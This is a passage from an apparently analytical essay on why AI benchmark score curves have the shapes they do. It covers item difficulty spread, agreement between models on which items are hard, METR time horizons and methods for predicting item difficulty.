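| Bank-World | Gemini | 35–44% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Bank-World | Grok | 17–23% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Verus-SpecGym | GPT-5.3-Codex | 42–46% | 1.7–1.8 |
| PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | GPT-5.1 | 21–41% | 1.3–1.7 |

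None of these results is near 0 or 100%. The share varies about threefold between models on the same 25 banking tasks, so it depends on the model as well as the benchmark. More accurate models don't always have a higher share. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent from run to run.

The last column depends on the assumption of equal logistic curves, which real items only roughly satisfy. Guessing lowers the share, which probably matters for the multiple-choice questions in PHREEQC-MCQ-200. Broken items that no model can pass raise it. A model's own quirks also raise it, because a model that always solves one item and always fails another has a high share even if other models find the second item easier. A high share is therefore necessary for items to have sharp thresholds that are shared across models, but it isn't enough to show that they do.

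Retraining a model repeatedly, instead of having the same model answer repeatedly, gives comparable numbers. The share is 72% for the smallest BERT and 63% for the largest, calculated from the variances that Zhong and colleagues published for MNLI.

### The mixture differs by benchmark

Among the six benchmarks that Hu and colleagues examined, TriviaQA comes closest to being a collection of items that flip. Its score rises by 58 percentage points along the Qwen3 line, so at least 58% of its items improve, and the improvements are large and concentrated. Even so, a quarter of its items have a significant reversal. On PopQA, at most 38% of items rise at all across the same models. GPQA has both gradual and reversing items, and more than half of its items break the expected order. MATH has few reversals, so it better fits the assumption that item curves only go up. These categories overlap,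 because an item can rise overall and still have a significant dip.

The table's results for recent models also show that many items are partly solved at any given time. Difficulty spread can still be the main cause of a wide benchmark curve, because item curves can be fairly gradual and still be much steeper than the benchmark curve. For a model that scores 50% on items with normally distributed difficulties and equal discrimination, a between-item share of 50% means that difficulty spread accounts for roughly 70% of the curve's total variance. At a share of 40% it accounts for a little over half, and at 20% only about a quarter. By that rough conversion, difficulty spread would be the larger contributor in six of the table's ten rows. For Grok on the banking tasks and GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, most of the curve's width would come from the gradual item curves.

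## Do AI models agree on which items are hard?

A single difficulty distribution can describe a benchmark only if largely the same items are hard for different models. A high between-item share doesn't show that different models solve the same items, and neither do their scores, because each score counts only the items that one model solved.

### The perfect order

The strictest form of agreement is a Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s for attitude questionnaires. On this scale, a stronger model solves every item a weaker one solves, plus some harder ones. A model's score therefore shows exactly which items it solved, since a model that scores 7 out of 10 must have solved the seven easiest. Models A to E formed a Guttman scale in the toy test with sharp thresholds.

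If two models both score 50% on a large benchmark whose items form a Guttman scale, they have solved the same half of the items. If one model's successes are instead independent of the other's, the items that both models solved make up only a quarter of the benchmark.

| Share of items | Same order | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 50% | 25% |
| Only the first solves | 0% | 25% |
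| Only the second solves | 0% | 25% |
| Neither solves | 50% | 25% |

If one model scores 80% and another 50%, they must differ on at least 30% of the items, even if they rank the items identically by difficulty. A better test of whether they agree on the order of difficulty is how often the weaker model succeeds where the stronger one fails. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) uses the term "dominance probability" for the share of items that one given model gets right and another gets wrong. On a Guttman scale, the weaker model's dominance probability is zero. If the two models' results were independent, it would be 50% × 20%, or 10%.

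### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree on most items even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models at 90% both succeed on 81% of items and both fail on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard correction for this, called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

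Two models agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. The value of k is 1 for the 50% models that solve the same items and 0 for the independent pair. It is harder to interpret when the models' scores differ. A Guttman pair at 50% and 80% agrees on 70% of items, and chance agreement is 50%, so k is 0.4 even though the 80% model solves every item the 50% model solves.

Gradual items also lower k. If one model takes a test twice, its two runs differ on item i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is its success rate on that item. The k between the two runs then equals the between-item share, so a model with a share of 50% has an error consistency of only 0.5 with itself. If two different models have the same score and each has a share of 50%, a k of 0.5 between them means they have the same success rate on every item. With one answer per item, an analyst can't tell whether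 a lower k comes from a different order of difficulty or from luck.

Goel and colleagues designed a measure, CAPA, that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It uses the probability each model gives to every option to calculate how often the two would choose the same one, then corrects for chance in the same way. This suits their purpose, which is to find models with the same blind spots, but it combines whether two models miss the same items with whether they give the same wrong answers, and the running-total account has to keep these separate.

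Suppose two models each score 50% on four-option questions and put all their probability on one option per question. Chance agreement is then 33%. If they fail exactly the same items but choose among the wrong options at random, CAPA is 0.5. If they fail independent sets of items but always choose the same wrong option when both fail, CAPA is 0.25. So CAPA can be well below 1 when models agree perfectly on which items are hard, and above 0 when they share no order of difficulty.

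### The same order in image classifiers

Researchers found strong agreement between image classifiers before they looked for it in large language models. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random starting point. At every stage of training after the first few passes through the data, either nearly all the copies classified a given image correctly or nearly none did. As training continued, images moved from the group that nearly none classified correctly to the group that nearly all did.

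For each image, the researchers calculated the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training. These values correlated at 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another design, DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with almost twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify, then learned others, much as a Guttman scale requires.

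An image's difficulty depends on the kind of learner as well as the image. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers instead of training a neural network, learned a smaller set of images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. Networks trained on artificial striped patterns had no strong common order, and neither did networks that had to memorise random labels.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also reports that image classifiers were highly similar, but notes that two models can be 85% similar and still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. When the gap is the full 15 points, only the stronger model solves the items they disagree on, so the pair forms a Guttman scale.

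### Language models share many wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for every pair of models, how often their wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

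| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choices | Pairs above the random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

More accurate models matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, shared architectures. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in CAPA among 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, which reduces the effect of one company reusing its own work. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

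These results show that models share misconceptions, or at least share preferences for certain wrong options. They are weaker evidence that items fall in the same order of difficulty for different models. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only items that both models got wrong, so it can't show whether models tend to fail the same items.

Other figures from Goel and colleagues allow a more direct check. The researchers paired smaller models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with larger ones (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. After training on correct labels, the smaller models averaged 79.2% accuracy and the larger ones 86.3%. On average, at least one model in the pair was right on 89.2% of items, so only the smaller model was right on 2.9%. That share would be zero on a Guttman scale and about 11% if the two models' errors were independent. By this measure, the pairs were nearly three-quarters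 of the way from independence to a Guttman scale, though the calculation is approximate because it uses averages over tasks. Luck in training probably explains some of the 2.9%, as it did for BERT.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for a shared order in another way. They took 12 language models' results on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and fitted an item response model that gives each language model a single ability. It correctly predicted about 80% of the held-out right-or-wrong marks. This is good evidence that a single ability can predict much of how the models perform, although the test was fairly easy. The models ranged in strength from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, and the benchmarks ranged in difficulty from HellaSwag to GPQA, so knowing that a model was strong or a benchmark was easy would already have helped a great deal.

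None of these averages guarantees a common order on a particular benchmark, and the frequent reversals on GPQA suggest that agreement there is weaker.

### Agreement without shared difficulty

#### Wrong answer keys

If an item's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. These shared errors can make accurate models look more alike than weak models do, even if the accurate models haven't converged.

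Suppose 5% of the items on a four-option benchmark have wrong answer keys, and two models give the true answer to all of those. On the other items, they fail independently and choose wrong options at random. If both models score 50%, their answers match on 46% of the items where both are marked wrong. If both score 90%, their answers match on 97% of them, because the models make few real mistakes and most of their shared failures come from the wrong keys. Error consistency also rises, from 0.05 to 0.47. Wrong keys could explain some of the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found, though this example can't show how much.

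#### Copied errors

Two models may also share mistakes because one derives from the other or because a company sells the same model under two names. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A leaderboard with many such pairs has fewer independent models than entries.

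Known links between models, however, explain only a small part of their agreement. In the researchers' regression for the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and sharing an architecture added about 8. For two models of average accuracy that shared neither, the predicted rate was still about 40%, three times the random level. Undeclared copying is harder to rule out, since a developer can train a model on a competitor's outputs without disclosing it.

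#### Shared training data

Language models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so most models may solve a difficult question early if its answer appears on many web pages, and fail an easy one if it concerns an obscure place. Zhou and colleagues report that many benchmark items show signs of having been in the training data themselves, which is called contamination.

Unlike wrong answer keys, shared training data can produce a real common order of difficulty, and the running total of solved items would still follow it. But the thresholds would then depend partly on the training text, so they could differ between models trained on different text. When Hacohen and colleagues trained image networks on separate random portions of the same dataset, the networks learned a common set of test images in almost the same order. This offers limited reassurance, because all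 the training examples still came from the same source. Human difficulty ratings offer a check from outside the models.

### One ability or several?

A common order of item difficulty also requires that a single ability account for most of the differences between models. If some models are good at coding and poor at mathematics, and others are the reverse, the order of difficulty on a benchmark that mixes the two will vary from model to model.

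*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined this question with 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Refusals usually counted as correct for harmful requests, while the other benchmarks rewarded truthful answers or helpful answers to harmless requests. For the 134 models with complete data, the researchers estimated a separate ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

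They interpreted the three factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context, but they were confident only that there were at least two factors. An analysis of individual items supported this. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, while a third helped about half as much and a fourth added little.

The benchmarks even rank models differently. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more readily does better on the first two and worse on the third. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of item could therefore have a nearly flat score curve as models refused more readily, even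 if each item's curve were steep.

Models with similar abilities often passed different items. In 41 pairs, the two models were too similar for a 40-item test to distinguish them on any of the eight benchmarks, yet their marks differed on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items. Some of these differences are noise. When collection was repeated, the median rate of changed marks was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for about 320 of the 1,052 differences.

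Safety benchmarks partly measure how a model is inclined to behave, so they are a hard test of the single-ability assumption. Capability benchmarks usually have a stronger common factor, as in Ruan and colleagues' data, though Kearns's results suggest that the size of this factor depends on how scores are scaled. Epoch AI's second component separates coding from vision and mathematics, which fits the uneven results of Claude models.

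#### Is the common factor weakening?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that models are becoming more specialised. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, the first principal component explained 90% of the variation. In tests of human intelligence, it typically explains 40 to 60%.

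He then left out GPQA Diamond and analysed each period separately:

| Release period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Specialisation could plausibly explain the fall, since the last group includes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. But four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. The benchmarks were also close to their ceilings by then. When most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, which weakens the test's correlation with other tests.

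When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance. This isn't strong evidence for a single ability either, because the sample covers years of progress. Newer models do better than older ones on everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate. After he removed the linear trend in each benchmark's scores over time, the first component's share for the five-benchmark set fell from 90% to 77%. The 77% figure is probably the fairest of his estimates, and it indicates a large common factor but allows for real differences between models.

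Krakauer's data are all whole-benchmark scores, so they can't show whether models agree on which items within a benchmark are harder. Models might differ in their relative strength at coding and mathematics but still agree on which mathematics problems are hard. Such differences would be a bigger problem for a broad test such as MMLU than for a narrow one such as OTIS Mock AIME.

### What disagreement does to the score curve

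Suppose each item has a shared difficulty, and each model's own difficulty for it is a little higher or lower. If the deviations are independent of the shared difficulties, their variance adds to the other two parts:

**total variance = shared spread² + disagreement² + π²/(3a²)**

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' departures from the shared difficulty and a is the discrimination that a single model's repeated runs would show.

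With discrimination 2, a shared spread of 1 and no disagreement, the benchmark slope is 1.34. A disagreement of 1 lowers the slope to 1.08, and raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 4.1 units of capability instead of 3.3. The curve is still smooth and S-shaped, so the average scores don't show that the models are solving different items.

Disagreement between models also makes item curves look more gradual than they are. An analyst who estimates the curves from many models, with one answer from each, can't separate disagreement from chance within a model. In this example, the estimated discrimination would be about 1.34 instead of 2. With repeated runs of only one model, the analyst instead counts that model's quirks as part of the difficulty spread. Separating shared difficulty, disagreement, and chance requires repeated runs from several models.

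The deviations may also go in the same direction across a whole benchmark. Half the models might be one unit better at a coding benchmark than their general capability suggests, and the other half one unit worse. If each group's curve has a slope of 1.34, then at the capability where the average score is 50%, models in one group score 79% and those in the other 21%. A single curve fitted to all of them would again have a slope of about 1.08, although neither group follows it. In this case, the disagreement is visible as scatter in the scores. This happens on OTIS Mock AIME, where three models with almost equal index values have widely different scores.

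Disagreement also affects the union of solved items, which is the set of items that at least one model has solved. On a Guttman scale, the union is no larger than the best model's set. The table shows the expected union for several models that each score 50% and have sharp thresholds. In the middle column, difficulties are normally distributed, and half of the variance in each model's difficulties is shared across models and half is specific to that model.

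| Number of models | Same order | Half shared | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 99.8% |

The share of items that at least one AI has solved can therefore be much higher than the best score. The best-score curve can also hide losses. When a new company's model takes the lead by 5 percentage points, it may have solved 10% of the items for the first time and failed another 5% that the previous leader solved. If items are gradual, luck also raises the share solved by at least one AI, because even a single model will eventually solve extra items if it is run repeatedly. A fair comparison would give the best model as many attempts as there are models in the group.

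## Can an item's difficulty be measured without looking at AI scores?

Most of the item difficulties described so far come from AI models' answers. The fewer models solve an item, the higher its difficulty. Models are then bound to solve the items roughly in order of difficulty, because that order only summarizes which items they solved. The circularity objection to the running-total account is that difficulties calculated from the scores can't explain those scores.

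The objection is weaker when researchers estimate difficulties from one group of models and test them on another, since the new models could have found different items hard. But the estimates may hold up only because the models resemble one another, and the test doesn't show what makes an item hard. Predicting the score curve of a benchmark that no model has taken requires another source of difficulty estimates, such as the time people need for an item, ratings of the skills it demands, or its wording.

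### Human working time

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, without using any AI results. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the average (geometric mean) of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

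Each model then attempted every task about eight times. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% horizon, h. The chance of solving a task of length t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function and β is the steepness of the model's curve. Log h takes the place of capability and log t the place of item difficulty. Unlike an ordinary item difficulty, t is fixed in advance, so only h and β depend on how the model performs.

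Human time predicts model success well on these tasks. The models' average success rate on a task falls as the logarithm of human time rises, with an R² of about 0.8. R² is that high largely because the tasks vary so much in length. If they ran only from 10 minutes to 8 hours, with the same trend and the same scatter around it, R² would drop to about a third. Kwa and colleagues also found a jump in success between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones, which come from separate collections, so some of the fit may reflect a difference between collections.

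#### The slope between two horizons

Two time horizons are enough to work out how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures appear in METR's announcement, as given in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

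The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 between the two, so each doubling of task length lowers them by about 0.41. Going from 90% to 10% success takes a drop of 4.39 in log-odds, which is 10.8 doublings, or about a 1,800-fold increase in task length. The curve would fall from 90% at 7 minutes to 10% at 206 hours. The long end is extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours and the curve still predicts 26% success there.

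These measurements are out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original suite with one of 228 tasks, including 31 that are at least 8 hours long, up from 14. In March 2026, METR also removed a penalty from its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That note gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the horizons in the table are calculated from the percentage changes in the note.

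| Model and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Log-odds per doubling | Range from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.41 | 1,800-fold |
| Opus 4.6, larger suite, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 | 1,600-fold |
| Opus 4.6, larger suite, slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.58 | 190-fold |

The shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did, so the 190-fold range is probably more reliable for Opus 4.6. It is also closer to the results for earlier models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies ranges of about 80-fold to 290-fold.

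A few failures on easy tasks can make a model's own curve much flatter. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The task length at which the curve falls to 10% success would then be only about 100 times the length at 90%.

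Even a well-estimated slope doesn't show how abruptly a single task goes from failed to solved, because METR's curve plots one model's results across many tasks. Showing that would take an item response curve, which plots how models of different ability do on the same task.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, but they can't account for most of its width. METR estimates that 80% of the researchers' own length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. On a natural-log scale, that error has a variance of about 1.1, out of the total of 4.7 implied by the shared slope. The rest must come from gradual items and from tasks that are harder or easier for models than their length suggests.

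#### Where human time misleads

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. On a curve with Opus 4.5's slope, dividing a task's rated length by 18 would raise a predicted success rate of 50% to 84%. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, one issue involved writing simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three models failed it in about 30 attempts.

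Some kinds of task are also unusually hard for models. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources. Two of the hardest groups of tasks for their length required the model to work out a hidden function while keeping the number of tests low. Newer models may overcome such weaknesses suddenly. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one such task, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 83% of the time. The human time for the task hadn't changed, so its difficulty relative to other tasks must have shifted between the two models.

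Human time can also reflect things other than difficulty. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for models.

### Rating what an item demands

A long task may be tedious rather than hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by rating each item on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it takes. A rubric describes each level, from 0 to 5 or above, with examples. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative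 reasoning.

A question with ten simple sums requires no more quantitative reasoning than a question with one, but it gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model gets each sum right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. METR's method would rate the ten-sum question as harder because it takes a person longer, whereas the rubrics record the extra work on a separate scale.

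The researchers had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks and checked its ratings against people's. They then collected the results of 15 language models and trained a predictor for each one to tell from an item's ratings whether that model would solve it. The ratings gave better predictions than methods based on the item's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. This advantage is important because a predictor that had only learned which familiar topics were hard should do badly on a new benchmark.

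The test measured how well right and wrong answers could be predicted, so its result can't be compared with METR's R² of 0.8, which is a share of the variation in item difficulty. The 18 ratings also don't place an item at a single point on a capability scale. The ratings don't use AI results, but the predictors use those results to learn how much weight to give each demand. An AI rater's own difficulty with a question could also affect its rating, which is why the comparison with human raters matters.

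Human and model difficulty differ most clearly on features that have little to do with thinking. A model may solve a demanding item because it saw something similar in training, or guess the answer because the question offers only a few options. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate guessability separately from the 18 demands, and expect familiarity, volume and guessability to explain much of why model success is predictable.

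### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

If difficulty lies in the question itself, a program should be able to estimate it before any model has answered. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, an earlier paper from the team behind *Item Response Scaling Laws*, using 22 datasets and answers from 172 models. They used Llama-3-8B to convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from those numbers.

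The predicted difficulties worked almost as well in a Rasch model as difficulties estimated separately for each question. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the Rasch model with separately estimated difficulties reached 0.83 on held-out answers. Accurate estimates of the AI models' abilities raise AUC as well as accurate estimates of question difficulty, so this result doesn't show how much of the variation in difficulty the text explains.

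In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) measured that share directly. They first estimated item difficulties from the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models. They then showed another language model sets of hard and easy questions and asked it to describe how they differed. One feature it described was "must derive a rate, ratio or percentage instead of just applying one". A separate model marked which questions had each feature, and a linear regression predicted difficulty from the features.

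The table shows R² for questions not used in the fitting. BBH here means six logical-reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and RoBERTa is a small language model trained to predict difficulty. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than using the average difficulty for every question.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features described in words | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
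| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 embedding with a linear formula | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate after ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

The embedding row is the closest to the method of Truong and colleagues, and it explains only a fifth of the variation on GSM8K. Combining RoBERTa with the described features raised GSM8K's R² to 0.47, so the two methods capture partly different information. BBH is easier to predict, perhaps because its puzzles follow templates with recognisable features. For instance, having to order at least five objects makes a puzzle about 1.4 log-odds harder.

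Nearly all the text-based methods failed on WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out which of two things a blank refers to. Human annotators did much better. When shown two items, they agreed with the models' order of difficulty 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.45 if both sets of difficulties are normally distributed. A better method could exceed this figure, because it measures only how much human judgement captures, although Cui and colleagues treat it as a ceiling.

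Some of the gap between human and model difficulty comes from wrong reference answers. About 1% of GSM8K items had one, and these items were 3.7 log-odds harder than the others. A model with a 98% chance on an ordinary item would have roughly an even chance on one of these. This kind of difficulty wouldn't show up in the time a person needs to solve the problem or in a rating of its demands.

Difficulty might also be estimated from how much text similar to a question a model's training data contained. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question is hard for a model when there was little similar text, but they leave the idea for others to test.

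#### Changing the question

In their most persuasive experiment, Cui and colleagues had a language model edit questions so that each gained or lost one of the described features, with as little other change as possible. For example, a problem about the exercise needs of four dogs became a problem about three. They then tested 17 models on the original and edited versions of the GSM8K questions, and 16 models on those of the BBH questions. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

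On GSM8K, edits meant to make questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. On BBH, accuracy fell from 61% to 37% after the first kind of edit and rose from 37% to 65% after the second. Most individual edits worked as intended. On GSM8K, these included 100 of the 141 edits meant to make a question harder and 47 of the 51 meant to make one easier. Rewriting a question can also fix an ambiguity or a wrong answer key, which may partly explain why edits meant to make questions easier succeeded more often.

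The features came from AI answers to other questions, but the researchers predicted the direction of each change before testing any model on the edited version, so circularity can't have produced this result.

### How hard the models work

The number of tokens a model uses to reason before answering indicates how much effort it spends on a problem. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 published models, many at several levels of reasoning effort, on 820 original problems that require several kinds of thinking at once. A problem's fitted difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the average number of tokens used on it, much as METR found with the logarithm of human time.

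Token count is the least independent of the measures, because both the difficulties and the token counts come from the same models' attempts at the same problems. Taking the token counts from one group of models and the difficulties from another would be a stricter test. A rising average also doesn't show how much of the variation in difficulty the token counts explain, since individual problems may lie far from the trend. The counts include the prompt, so a longer question raises the total even if the model does no extra work.

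Not every hard problem requires long work, either. In one GIM problem, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. A model that misses the clue might give a short, wrong answer, and a person could spend an hour in the archives without noticing it.

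### How far the circle is broken

Human time comes closest to measuring difficulty independently of AI scores. Models released between 2019 and 2025 failed long tasks more often than short ones, which using human time did not guarantee. The success of METR's shared slope is also weak evidence that log time is a reasonable scale for difficulty. If weak and strong models have equally steep curves against log time, multiplying a task's length by ten makes it harder by the same amount anywhere on the scale. But a shared slope can also predict better simply because separate slopes are noisy.

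But this evidence comes mostly from software tasks with a huge range of lengths. Few benchmarks include timed human attempts, and some builders choose items because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. This selection keeps only the quick questions that are unusually hard for models, so human time should predict model difficulty less well on such benchmarks.

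Predicting an item's difficulty from its text reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the predictors learn from AI answers to other items. Since these predictions can fail, as they did on WinoGrande, their success on other benchmarks is evidence that difficulty depends on the question. On GSM8K, however, even the best combination leaves more than half of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Little of that can be sampling error, because thousands of models answered each item.

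Independent evidence therefore supports a rough order of difficulty, but it gives much less support for the spread and shape of the difficulty distribution, which determine a benchmark curve. A curve calculated from predicted difficulties instead of estimated ones would be too steep, because regression pulls predictions towards the average. With an R² of 0.37, the predicted difficulties have only about 60% of the true spread.

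## Why are some benchmark curves steeper than others?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model needs about 10 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on OTIS Mock AIME and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues attribute such differences to how widely item difficulty varies within each benchmark, but several other causes could produce the same slope.

### Six slopes on one scale

Epoch AI publishes models' index values and their scores on GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. The slopes below for these three benchmarks come from least-squares fits of a logistic curve to those data. The ARC-AGI and WeirdML slopes are Epoch AI's own. The WinoGrande slope comes from Ho and colleagues, who fix it at 1 per capability unit. Comparing the capabilities they list for 17 models with the same models' index values shows that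 one capability unit equals about 22 index points.

| Benchmark | Benchmark slope (log-odds per index point) | 95% range | Index points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.27 | 0.24–0.30 | 10 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | unknown | 13 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.18, if the curve is logistic | 18 (extrapolated) |
| GSM8K | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 | 23 |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | unknown | 35 |
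| WinoGrande | 0.04 | fixed by convention | about 60 |

The ranges are too narrow because the fits treat index values as exact and related models as independent. The index is also partly based on the same scores, which makes any benchmark in it look more orderly than it is. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, according to its staff profile *Alexander Barry*, so the current slopes may differ. The order at the top and bottom of the table is probably right, but the order in the middle is less certain.

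WinoGrande's curve is shallow partly because of guessing. Each question has two options, so random guessing scores about 50%, but the fitted curve starts at zero and has to be shallow to fit scores that start near 50%. Correcting for guessing would raise the curve's slope by about 30% for scores between 73% and 88%, but it would still be the shallowest of the six.

The FrontierMath slope is especially uncertain because the table ends in September 2025, when the highest score was 27%, so the upper part of the curve is pure extrapolation. OTIS Mock AIME shows how extrapolating from low scores can mislead. None of its 37 models with an index below 131 scores above 29%. They average about 2% near an index of 120 and 8% near 128. A logistic curve through those two averages has a slope of 0.17 and reaches 50% at an index of 142. The curve fitted to all 85 models is steeper, with a slope of 0.27,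 and reaches 50% at a lower index, 137.5.

Ho and colleagues say the same error probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. These benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat part of the curve.

### How finely a benchmark measures

Near a score of 50%, one index point adds about 6.7 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME and 3.1 on GSM8K. Scores typically differ from the fitted curve by 7 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME and 11 on GSM8K. Dividing that difference by the gain per index point, as one would for a sensor, gives an error in estimated capability of about 1.1 index points for OTIS Mock AIME and 3.6 for GSM8K.

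A steep benchmark therefore measures capability precisely, but only over a short range. At a score of 95% on OTIS Mock AIME, one more index point of capability adds only 1.3 percentage points to the score. If scores there differed from the curve by just 3 percentage points, the capability estimate would be off by more than 2 index points.

How precisely a benchmark measures capability depends on noise as much as slope. If two benchmarks have the same slope but scores on one scatter twice as widely, that one measures capability half as precisely.

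### Widening the difficulty spread

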